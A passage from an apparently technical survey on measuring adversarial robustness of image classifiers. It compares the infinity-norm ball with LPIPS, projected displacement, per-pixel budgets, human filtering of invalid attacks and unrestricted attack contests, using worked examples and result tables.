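The LPIPS-trained network withstood all four attacks on more images than the network trained on those attacks. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, LPIPS training reached 32.5% accuracy against five attacks, versus 0.5% for infinity-norm training. This is good evidence that the perceptual set covers many harmless changes that the ball leaves out. But the LPIPS-trained CIFAR-10 network was 15 points less accurate on clean images than the one trained with the infinity norm, and it is far from robust within the perceptual set.

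A more basic weakness is that all such neural distances are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attacks, as Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. AlexNet, whose activations LPIPS compares, labelled near-identical copies of ordinary photographs "ostrich". LPIPS can overstate a harmless change if those activations change greatly while the picture looks the same. If an attacker can keep the activations nearly constant while the picture changes, the set can again include images whose correct label has changed.

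### Measuring direction as well as size

Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure that needs no neural network. Their "projected displacement" asks how far a change moves an image towards known images of other classes. For an image x and a change δ, it is

threat(x, δ) = max over x̃ of max(0, δ · u) / (½‖x̃ − x‖₂), where u = (x̃ − x)/‖x̃ − x‖₂

Here x̃ runs over stored training images with a different label from x, 50 per class in the ImageNet experiments. The vector u points from x to x̃, and δ · u is the distance the change covers in that direction. A threat of 1 means the change has covered half the distance to some x̃.

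For example, let x = (0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7) be a picture with a dark left half and a bright right half. Suppose the only stored image of another class is its mirror image, x̃ = (0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3). The two are 0.8 apart in the Euclidean norm, and u = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). We can compare two changes with an infinity norm of 0.2:

| Change | Resulting image | δ · u | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.2, +0.2, −0.2, −0.2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.4/0.4 = 1 |
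| (+0.2, +0.2, +0.2, +0.2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9) | 0 | 0 |

The first change erases the difference between the halves, while the second only brightens the picture. With its sign reversed, the first change would increase the contrast and also have a threat of 0. No norm can distinguish the first change from its reverse, because δ and −δ have the same norm.

The limit of 1 means that δ · u ≤ ½‖x̃ − x‖₂, which holds exactly when x + δ is at least as close to x as to x̃ in the Euclidean norm. The allowed set therefore contains the images that a nearest-neighbour rule would assign to x rather than to any stored image of another class. This again links a distance to a classifier, though a rather crude one. For example, people read the MNIST 3 as an 8 once strokes of brightness 0.4 close its left side. If the nearest stored 8 is the same figure with fully white strokes, the change covers 40% of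 the distance to it and has a threat of 0.8, so the set still contains the relabelled image.

An exact version of the measure avoids this by dividing by the distance at which the true label first changes in each direction. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier is robust at every image under this version with a limit of 1, so the test never penalises correct answers. But computing the exact version requires the true label of every possible image, which is what the classifier was supposed to learn.

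The experiments used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 30 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. The examples of unsafe changes were replacements of one photograph with another from a different class. No infinity-norm limit could exclude these replacements without also excluding many kinds of damage. A limit on projected displacement could, and so could a limit on DreamSim, a neural distance tuned on human similarity judgements. The test was fairly easy, because swapping the whole photograph is a much larger change than fading in a stroke.

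They also retested six robust ImageNet classifiers at 16/255, allowing only changes that also had a low threat. The best classifier's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and the weakest's from 4% to 17%. A rise was expected, because shrinking the set of allowed changes can't lower a classifier's true robust accuracy. The new figures may also be too high, because the researchers ran the ordinary AutoAttack and then moved its images into the smaller set, instead of designing an attack for that set.

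### Different budgets for different regions

A simpler alternative is to keep the box but give each pixel value its own budget εᵢ. Existing methods need almost no modification. Projected gradient descent clips each value to its own limits, and interval bounds start from ranges of different widths. For a linear classifier, the worst attack lowers the score by the sum of εᵢ|wᵢ|. The earlier four-pixel classifier had weights (1, −1, 1, −1) and a score of 0.1. With a budget of 0.03 for every pixel, the worst attack lowers the score by 0.12 and switches the class. Setting the first two budgets to zero limits the drop to 0.06, so the class stays the same.

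The difficulty is deciding which pixels get which budget. Redgrave and Czajka set the training budget to zero on the parts of an image that matter for its label, so the network could learn from fine detail there. For the bird photographs, which their detection study also used, people had outlined the relevant region. For CIFAR-10, a program picked the smallest set of pixel values that accounted for half of the total gradient of an adversarially trained network. An earlier method, PART, instead reduces the budget outside the important regions.

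The table gives clean accuracy, followed by robust accuracy at 8/255:

| Network | Full budget everywhere | PART | Zero budget on important parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.39% / 28.40% | 79.99% / 34.89% | 82.34% / 35.10% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 83.85% / 45.52% | 78.48% / 33.84% | 86.07% / 36.50% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 34.63% / 4.59% | 46.68% / 4.19% | 52.28% / 5.04% |

On CIFAR-10, the two opposite methods both raised robust accuracy for the smaller network and lowered it for the larger one. This suggests that restricting the training attack matters at least as much as where the restriction applies. The experiment changed only the training. At test time, the attacker could still alter every pixel, so success was still measured against the infinity-norm ball.

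A regional budget's usefulness as a test would depend on the accuracy of its map. If the map protects only the ink of an MNIST 3, an attacker can still turn it into an 8 by adding strokes in the background.

### Removing images that people cannot label

Instead of changing the set, testers can ask people which attacked images are still valid. Bartoldson and colleagues removed from the CIFAR-10 test the 727 photographs that AutoAttack had made invalid, which left 9,273:

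| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 |
|---|---|---|
| Their best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated accuracy of people | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Both figures rise by about six points, which brings the benchmark's ceiling closer to 100% but still leaves the network about 17 points behind people. The human figure rises largely because most of the removed images were ones that people had got wrong.

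The list of removed photographs depends on the network under attack. AutoAttack made those images to fool this network, and it would make different changes against another. It could leave some of the 727 recognisable and spoil others that are still in the test. The shorter test also favours the original network, which failed on all 727. If a second network also scored 73.71% on the full test but got 300 of the 727 right, it would score 76.3% on the shorter test and appear three points worse than the original. A fair comparison would need new human labels for each network's attacked images.

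People can also check a classifier's categories using more than attacked images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studied ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, trained for the usual budget of 4/255. It concludes that a classifier can meet the robustness criterion and still draw category boundaries very differently from people, so checking alignment with human judgement requires direct behavioural tests.

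### Contests without a fixed budget

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes dropping the limit on changes. In its contest, a classifier has to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers have its code and weights and may submit any picture, including one they drew or photographed themselves. An attack succeeds if the classifier confidently answers "bicycle" for a picture that every human judge agrees clearly shows a bird, or the reverse.

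The classifier may abstain on any attack image, but it must correctly label at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures, so it can't abstain on everything. A single confident mistake breaks a defence, and the first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money. Because there are only two classes and they are very different, people can agree on the true label of almost any picture, which would be much harder with ImageNet's many dog breeds.

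The organisers began with a warm-up that used three fixed attacks: 1,000 images from an infinity-norm ball, 1,000 rotated and shifted images, and 100 images with small Euclidean changes. The contest's GitHub page, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, shows that an undefended network got 92.2% of the rotated and shifted images right but only 1.6% of the infinity-norm ones. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a network that scored 100% on all three. (Each score covers the 80% of images on which the network was most willing to answer.)

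The organisers then announced that they were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest, which seems never to have opened. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the announcement to April 2020 and the last change to the code to September 2020. In December 2025, another listing, Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, still gave the same date for the last change. The perfect warm-up score is weak evidence of how the entry would have done in the main contest, because Brown and colleagues had expected many entries to do well on the fixed attacks without resisting new ones.

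*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a later competition to find more realistic ways of generating unrestricted attacks. It used 15,000 ImageNet pictures.

### Why the ball has survived

The alternatives fix some of the ball's faults, but each gives up something that makes the ball easy to use:

| Test | Can a program check an image? | Can an attack search the set? | Can a verifier cover the set? | How well does it match people? |
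|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-norm ball | Yes, by comparing pixels | Yes, with simple clipping | Yes, for some networks | Poorly for shifts and large budgets |
| LPIPS | Yes, by running a network | Yes, approximately | Hard, because the proof must cover the distance too | Well on average, for noticing changes |
| Projected displacement | Yes, with stored images | Yes, the set is convex | Possible in principle, since the limits are linear | Separates common damage from swapped photographs |
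| Regional budgets | Yes, given a map | Yes, with simple clipping | Yes, as for the ball | Depends on the map |
| Ball without invalid images | Only after people have labelled the attacks | Yes, as for the ball | Yes, for the remaining photographs | Better, for the network people checked |
| Open contest | No, people judge each image | Yes, by any means | No | Best, for clear pictures |

The tests that follow human judgement most closely need people to judge every new attack. Automatic tests need a reference network, a set of stored images or a map, and laboratories that choose different ones will get different scores. But an infinity-norm budget of 8/255 means the same thing in every laboratory, so researchers can compare a new result with years of earlier ones.

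The ball's convenience has also outweighed its faults on CIFAR-10, because most failures of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network were still real mistakes. If robust accuracy approaches 90%, most failures may no longer be real mistakes, and the case for replacing the ball would be much stronger.
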